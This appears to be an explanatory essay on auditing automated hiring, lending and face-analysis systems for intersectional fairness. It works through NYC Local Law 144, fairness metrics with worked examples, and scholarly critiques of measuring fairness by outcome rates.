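The official rule contains an example of how this exclusion can matter. In its sample table for a selection tool, the only impact ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so the auditor could leave their ratio out. The tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of unfairness but a good reason to collect more data.

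Local Law 144 sets no passing score for an audit. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city has not set a standard for statistical significance either.

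For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group above the median score. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this can miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose two equally large groups each have half their members above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of candidates, it might still interview 18% of one group and 2% of the other. An audit should use the employer's own cut-off.

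Auditors also leave out people whose sex or race is unknown, though they must report how many there are. The city doesn't allow them to infer the missing information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A hiring process could combine a fair screening tool with unfair interviews, or the reverse.

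**Compliance.** For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and had found 116 by early November 2024, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. When they considered the possible effects of missing demographic data, many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios. Of these, 96% were above 0.8, but a fifth had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The high pass rate is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, since employers with poor results may be less likely to publish them.

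The absence of an audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer broke the law or the law doesn't cover its tool.

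In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits.

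Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Stricter enforcement could lead to more published audits, but it wouldn't add a pass mark or remove the 2% exception.

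### When the mistake is the harm

Face analysis needs a different measure from hiring. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. The systems mislabelled 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 0.7% to 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 1.7% to 7.1% of lighter-skinned women, according to Kong. They mislabelled less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

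Demographic parity makes no sense for a gender classifier, because a perfect one would label every woman "female" and no men, making the outcome rates as different as possible. The auditor should compare error rates, using differences as well as ratios. If a system is wrong about 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, the ratio between their error rates is infinite. The ratio between their accuracy rates is 0.79, which makes the problem look mild. The difference of 20.8 percentage points is easier to interpret than either ratio.

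Kong attributes the errors partly to training images that showed mostly white people and men. Developers can address this by collecting better data, without making the system worse for anyone.

The figures from 2018 no longer describe those companies' products. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies. But Amazon and Kairos, which the original study did not test, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. Public audits may therefore have pushed the named companies to improve without having the same effect on their competitors.

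More recent tests found large gaps in a different task, matching a face to a database. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of software that police use to search a national collection of photographs. At one of the settings tested, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so the overall figure understates the risk to Black women and overstates the risk to Black men. False positives are the right errors to compare here because a false match could lead police to investigate an innocent person. The setting matters too, because a stricter one returns fewer false matches but may miss more true ones.

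### A lending case with a confounder

Suppose a bank approves 90% of applications for small loans and 40% of applications for large loans, whatever the applicant's race or sex:

| | Small loans | Large loans | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Black women | 45 of 50 (90%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) |

Overall, the bank approves Black women at 66% of the rate for white men, but within each loan size it approves both groups at the same rate. If applicants freely chose how much to borrow, the comparison within each loan size is the better test of the bank's approval decisions. But if the bank's staff advised white men, but not Black women, to ask for smaller amounts, adjusting for loan size would hide the unfair treatment. The auditor should find out who received advice before choosing a comparison.

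One version of Ghosh and colleagues' ratio allows for legitimate factors, but it compares only people who have the factor. If the factor were "asked for a small loan", the bank could refuse every Black woman who asked for a large one and still get a perfect score. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison for every loan size, as differential fairness with confounders requires.

### The measures compared

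The table compares the main measures against the five requirements. "Yes" under D means that a measure applies the same standard to groups of any size, not that small groups have enough data for a reliable estimate.

| Measure | A. Several attributes | B. Every combination | C. Each attribute alone | D. Minority groups | E. Structural disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, one attribute at a time | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only gaps beyond the threshold |
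| Local Law 144 ratios | Sex and race only | Sex and race only | Sex and race only | Not below 2% | Requires publication, not correction |
| Subgroup fairness ($\gamma$) | Yes | Yes | If listed separately | No | Yes, but weakly for small groups |
| Gap from the average, without the size weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differential fairness ($\epsilon$) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest outcome rate divided by highest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
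| $\epsilon$ for error rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $\epsilon$ with confounders | Yes | Within each level | Within each level | Yes | Not disparities due to the confounder |
| Bias amplification | Yes | Limits only the largest ratio | No guarantee | Yes | No |

Bias amplification fails requirement C because a new disparity can replace an old one. If a system removed a threefold gap by race and created a threefold gap by sex, the amplification would be zero.

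A high score on any of these measures doesn't prove that the unfairness is specific to a combination of attributes. Kanubala and Valera tested subgroup fairness, differential fairness and two related measures on artificial loan data in which they controlled the source of the bias. The measures responded more strongly when race and gender each had a separate effect than when only the combination mattered. To find out which kind of disadvantage is present, an auditor should compare the group's actual rate with the rate that the separate effects would predict, as in the hiring example.

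### What to write down

Before calculating any results, the organization should record:

- the decision, the stage of the process and the harm it wants to prevent, along with whom it consulted about that harm;
- the protected attributes and groups it will compare, and any it will leave out;
- the rate it will compare and, for error rates, who decided what counts as a correct answer;
- whether it will use a ratio, a difference or both, and for which outcomes;
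- the benchmark group and the reason for choosing it;
- the tolerance, any minimum rate for every group, and the reasons for both;
- any confounder it will adjust for, and its evidence that the confounder is legitimate;
- how precise an estimate must be to support a verdict, and how it will get more data on groups that fall short;
- who will act if the system fails, and whether the organization will stop using it in the meantime.

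## What a good score does not show

An organization could take all these steps, find nearly equal outcome rates across every intersectional group, and still run a system that many intersectionality theorists would call unfair. These theorists want to know how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression produce people's disadvantages, and an outcome rate shows only the result. Some critics want measures that also show where a gap comes from, while others think no comparison of rates could be enough.

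### Additive and interactive disadvantage

Disadvantage is *additive* if the combined effect of two attributes equals the sum of their separate effects, and *interactive* if the combination has an additional effect. The *interaction contrast*, which Kanubala and Valera applied to the *Parris* case, measures this additional effect as $P_{11}-P_{10}-P_{01}+P_{00}$, where $P$ is an approval rate. The first subscript is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the second is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. If the contrast is zero, the disadvantage is additive.

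The table shows three invented lenders, each with four groups of equal size.

| Lender | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast | $\epsilon$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0.405 | 0.0250 |
| One group | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 points | 0.405 | 0.0375 |
| Crossed | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −40 points | 0.405 | 0.0250 |

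At the additive lender, being a woman lowers the rate by 10 points and so does being Black, which puts Black women 20 points below white men. The contrast is 40 − 50 − 50 + 60 = 0. At the one-group lender, neither attribute alone lowers the rate, and the contrast is 40 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −20.

All three lenders have the same $\epsilon$, because it depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Totals by sex and by race don't distinguish the additive lender from the one-group lender either, because at both, women's rate is 10 points below men's and Black people's rate is 10 points below white people's. An auditor needs all four rates to tell them apart.

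The contrast combines four uncertain rates instead of the two in an ordinary comparison, so each group needs about twice as many members for the same precision. In the hiring case with 10,000 applicants, the contrast is −9 points, with a 95% interval from about −14 to −4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The result also depends on the scale. Suppose that being a woman and being Black each lower a credit score by the same amount, with no further penalty for the combination. Equal drops in score don't produce equal drops in approval rates, so the rates might be 90%, 77%, 77% and 55%. The contrast is then −9 points, although the effects on the score are additive.

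### An experiment with five sets of loans

To test whether common measures can distinguish these patterns, Kanubala and Valera simulated five datasets of 10,000 loan decisions each, in which about half the people are women and about half are Black, independently of each other. Education affects income, income affects savings, and income and savings affect the size of the loan. The datasets differ in how strongly sex, race and their combination influence the result:

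| Dataset | Sex | Race | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the decisions. Two compare the highest and lowest group rates, one compares each group with the average, and the fourth is subgroup fairness. Scores were lowest for the dataset with no bias and rose across those with single-attribute, intersectional, additive and compounded bias, in that order. Every measure also rose steadily with the strength of the bias, whether it was additive or interactive. They concluded that the measures respond more to additive than to interactive disadvantage and can't be used to tell the two apart.

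The second conclusion follows from the formulas. The first is doubtful, because the datasets didn't contain equally large gaps. Two of the measures depend only on the highest and lowest rates, so they could differ between datasets only if those rates differed. When the gap is the same, as it is for the invented lenders, $\epsilon$ is the same for additive and interactive disadvantage. The interactive lenders' $\gamma$ is at least as high as the additive lender's.

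Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each measure so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. A score near zero for the unbiased dataset therefore means only that it scored lower than the others, not that its measured disparity was close to zero. The rescaling also weakens their finding that models trained on the additive and compounded data amplified the disparities, because scores rescaled separately for the data and for the models' predictions aren't comparable in size.

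**The definition does not fit the dataset.** Kanubala and Valera call discrimination purely intersectional only if neither attribute has an average effect, but their intersectional dataset changes the results only for Black women, like the one-group lender. Black women are half of all women and half of all Black people, so lowering their rate by 20 points lowers the average for each of those groups by 10 points. Both attributes therefore have an average effect, and the dataset counts as compounded under the definition.

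With four equal groups, both average effects can be zero only if Black women have the same rate as white men, and white women have the same rate as Black men. The crossed lender and the two-by-two example from Kearns and colleagues both fit this description. The definition therefore excludes what people usually mean by discrimination against Black women in particular, where Black women fare badly and everyone else does well. A better definition, which the intersectional dataset would meet, would require no difference between white women and white men, or between Black men and white men.

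This is not an objection to requirement B, which protects every combination whatever causes a gap. A Black woman has a 40% chance of getting a loan at each of the three lenders, and she has reason to complain about all of them.

The source of a disparity matters more for diagnosing and correcting it. The additive lender might have one rule that penalizes career breaks and another that penalizes certain neighborhoods, and changing either would help Black women. At the one-group lender, a search for rules that disadvantage women or Black people in general would find little, because white women and Black men do as well as white men. The source can also matter in court, though *Parris* shows that a claimant can lose despite visible gaps on both attributes.

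Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that separate an attribute's direct effect from its effect through factors such as income, and from its interaction with other attributes. These methods rely on assumptions about what causes what, which can't be confirmed from the decisions alone. Even a correct analysis would explain only how a gap arises within the system, and some critics are more concerned with what happens outside it.

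### Comparing attributes without examining oppression

Kong argues that research on intersectional fairness should examine combinations of oppression, but that most of it examines combinations of attributes. On this view, Black women are disadvantaged because they live in a society where racism and sexism reinforce each other, not because they have two attributes. Dividing people into smaller groups doesn't explain how the two forms of oppression interact.

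Facial analysis is Kong's main example. The workers who collected the training images, which showed mostly white people and men, may have treated these groups as typical humans without noticing. But these workers are often badly paid and risk losing work if they ignore instructions. Mostly white, male teams of engineers who haven't studied the history of racism may not notice the problem either. Kong draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that well-meaning people following ordinary rules can sustain oppression. Equalizing the error rates would not change how these systems are made.

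Kong also denies that equal rates amount to fairness. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate program, and it admits a third of each group, or 10 white men and 1 Black woman. By one estimate from 2016, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy PhD in the United States. Equal admission rates would reproduce Black women's underrepresentation, so Kong suggests the program may need to admit two or even all three of the Black women.

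This example shows a tension between requirement E and the measure that Foulds and colleagues designed to meet it. If the program admitted two of the three Black women, $\epsilon$ would rise from 0 to 0.693. If it admitted all three, $\epsilon$ would be infinite, because the Black women's refusal rate would be zero. The measure therefore treats a correction beyond equal rates as unfair, even if the correction is meant to undo a structural disparity.

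Higher admission rates wouldn't change much when only three Black women apply. Kong mentions several likely reasons why so few apply, including a shortage of mentors, an unwelcoming culture and departments that don't take Black feminist thought seriously. Addressing these could do more than admitting one or two extra applicants, and in the United States it would be easier to defend legally than a preference based on race.

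Some injustices aren't about how things are distributed. Young argued that an opportunity is a condition that enables people to act, rather than a good they possess, like money, so a fair share of offers doesn't guarantee fair opportunities. Kong adds the example of a Google search for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" that returned pictures of Black women, while a search for professional hairstyles returned pictures of white women. Such results insult people without denying them a job or a loan, and compensation doesn't restore their dignity.

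These arguments lead Kong to distinguish between *weak fairness*, which removes bias from a system, and *strong fairness*, which uses the system to challenge oppression. For a tool that predicts reoffending, weak fairness means equal error rates, while strong fairness means asking whether the tool should be used to keep people in prison longer or to help them find housing, work and treatment.

Kong accepts that equal rates across intersectional groups are a step forward and doesn't expect computer scientists to end oppression alone. So the argument shows that equal rates are not sufficient for fairness, but large gaps can still be evidence of oppression. Crenshaw, for example, used hiring and promotion figures to show how the courts had failed Black women.

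### What 30 research papers discussed

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed how researchers use intersectionality. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", selected 30 papers from AI venues, and compared them with six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge identify in intersectional thought. They counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it addressed at least one of the three or four questions they had written for that theme.

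| Theme | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Complexity, such as overlapping identities | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationships between social structures | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

The papers often engaged with intersectionality only superficially. Most treated it as a comparison of smaller groups, and only 7% addressed at least three questions about relationships between structures.

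The reviewers criticize Foulds and Pan for mentioning interlocking systems of power in an abstract but not discussing power in the rest of the paper. They object to using the task of predicting reoffending as a test case for fairness because they think the task itself supports an unjust prison system. They also object when statisticians use data on white women and Black men to estimate results for Black women without stating the social assumptions behind the method.

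The last criticism matters in practice, because such estimates can hide the kind of interaction found at the one-group lender. The percentages deserve more caution. Papers that cited intersectional scholarship were more likely to discuss power than papers that didn't (64% against 25%), but only eight papers didn't cite it, so the 25% is two papers. Three people assessed 11 of the papers, while some of the others had only one assessor. The review also covers only what researchers wrote, so it doesn't measure how their systems affected people. Ovalle and colleagues say they don't reject comparisons between subgroups outright but want researchers to go further.

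### Ten desiderata and the case for not deploying a system

Mirsch and colleagues offer more detailed guidance. They call comparisons of subgroups *formal* fairness and propose a *substantive* alternative that also considers social context and power. It consists of ten *desiderata*, or things to aim for:

1. *Question the assumed neutrality of decisions.* Black women may have learned to resolve conflicts by dealing with racism, but a hiring system trained on CVs will miss this skill if applicants don't list it or employers don't value it.
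2. *Make positionality explicit.* Developers should state how their social position and assumptions influence the system, and share design decisions with the people it affects.
3. *Be precise and name oppression.* Talk of "algorithmic bias" can disguise racism or sexism as a technical fault.
4. *Question the meaning of social categories.* A single yes-or-no field for disability, for example, merges neurodivergent people with people who have impaired mobility, though they need different support.
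5. *Do not weigh or order oppressions.* Organizations that study only groups with plenty of data are in effect ranking the other groups' problems as less important.
6. *Map structures of power.* If a job placement service uses a German language test to judge migrants' "integration potential", an assessor should ask who chose the test, who owns the data and how caseworkers use the scores.
7. *Recognize that small actions can have large effects, which differ between groups.* One labor market program allocated its places fairly by its own criteria, but unemployment didn't fall, because the model had underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment.
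8. *Align a system's purpose with its context and impact.* Developers should start from the causes of a problem and consider solutions that don't involve software.
9. *Consider privileges as well as disadvantages.* An audit should check whether a system overrates advantaged groups, not just whether it underrates others.
10. *Recognize the potential of algorithms beyond critique.* Software can also expose discrimination, such as delivery services that neglect poor, racialized neighborhoods.

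The ninth applies even to the interaction contrast. If a lender approves 60% of white men and 40% of everyone else, only white men have an advantage. The contrast is still +20 points, which sounds reassuring because it means Black women do better than the separate effects of race and gender would predict.

The fifth is harder to put into practice. Mirsch and colleagues want organizations to choose categories by their importance in the context, not by how much data is available. That is a better basis, but an organization with a limited budget must still decide which groups to investigate first.

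The sixth and eighth desiderata lead to the argument that developers should sometimes not deploy a system. They should repair harms that their system directly causes. But if the foreseeable harms come mainly from entrenched social conditions that the system can't remedy, or if preventing them would take knowledge or resources that the developers lack, Mirsch and colleagues consider not deploying the system a necessary option. They also argue that if collecting more information about a vulnerable group would expose its members to surveillance or exploitation, and this risk outweighs the benefit, the organization should redesign the system so that it doesn't need the information.

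The rule usefully corrects the assumption that every unfair system needs a better algorithm. But entrenched conditions contribute to unequal results in nearly all hiring and lending, so the rule could exclude almost any system in those fields. It also needs a comparison with what would happen without the system. General Motors excluded Black women from production jobs in St. Louis without any software, and deciding not to deploy a system may leave decisions to managers who discriminate in the same way. An organization should therefore ask whether people would be better off with the system, the existing process or a third option.

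Mirsch and colleagues describe their requirements as minimal but say they are often complex and costly to implement. They call for studies of whether organizations can put them into practice.

### Recommendations for developers

Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, turn similar ideas into tasks for people who build AI systems. They grouped 206 recommendations from 63 conference papers into five themes: working with other disciplines, reflecting on the team's own position, sharing control with affected communities, analyzing power and social context, and using data and metrics critically. They discussed drafts with 27 participants from one Dutch research institute.

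The fifth theme includes the "zero question" of whether AI is suitable for the problem at all. They also advise teams to pay community members for their time, record disagreements, combine statistics with interviews, and let people complain collectively and anonymously. They mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities unfairly targeted 26,000 families over suspected fraud, disproportionately people with dual nationality. More equal error rates would not have given a family a way to contest the accusation.

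Workshop participants described several reasons developers may not follow this advice. One said that most project teams try to do as much as possible with the available data, without asking whether the analysis will answer the question. Others said that funding sometimes requires an AI solution, or that they were afraid of making mistakes with an unfamiliar approach. All the participants had chosen to attend, so other developers may be more reluctant. Vethman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked the recommendations against the priorities of activists or people whom AI systems have harmed.

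### Why measurable requirements still matter

A measurable requirement is useful because an organization can clearly fail it. If one group's hiring rate is 40% of another's, a regulator can demand an explanation, and a second auditor can repeat the calculation. It is much harder to show that an organization has failed to question its assumptions. A positionality statement may be sincere and change nothing, and a consultation may give the people consulted no real influence. Mirsch and colleagues say they don't want to reduce intersectionality to a checklist. This discourages box-ticking but also makes their desiderata difficult to enforce.

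Defenders of fairness measures have also claimed less for them than some critics suggest. Foulds and Pan call fairness metrics valuable tools but only "part of a solution", and warn that a mathematical definition alone is only a technical "band-aid". Kong quotes a later passage from the same paper as a proposal to reduce intersectional bias by "simply defining more fine-grained protected groups", but there Foulds and Pan were answering only the objection about fairness gerrymandering.

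The two sides therefore agree that a score isn't enough. They differ mainly over whether researchers should focus on better measures or on the institutions that use them. An assessor can examine both, because much of the evidence the critics want can also be checked.

### Evidence to request besides a score

Outcome rates don't show whether a system reaches its decisions in the same way for everyone. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, propose comparing the quality of the explanations for a model's decisions across intersectional groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts a gap as zero if the data can't confirm it, so a perfect score on its measure may only mean that a group has too few members.

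An assessor could ask for the following:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Where does a remaining gap come from? | Raw rates for every group at each stage of the process, and the interaction contrast with its margin of error |
| Does the system treat the same facts alike for everyone? | Explanations of decisions, compared across intersectional groups |
| Who is missing from the data? | Interviews with people who gave up or never applied, and a list of identities that the records leave out |
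| What happens to people afterwards? | Follow-up on their employment, debts or health, by group |
| Can people challenge a mistake? | The number of complaints, how long each one took and how many succeeded |
| Did affected people have any influence? | What they asked for, what the organization changed, and whether they could have stopped the project |
| Should the organization use the system at all? | The alternatives it considered, who made the decision, and what would cause it to withdraw the system |

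The assessor should check the answers independently where possible, for example by asking participants in a consultation whether the organization's account matches their own. Some of this evidence is as ambiguous as a low $\epsilon$. Few complaints may mean that the system makes few mistakes, or that people don't know a computer was involved, so the assessor should ask some of the people the system turned down whether they knew how to object.
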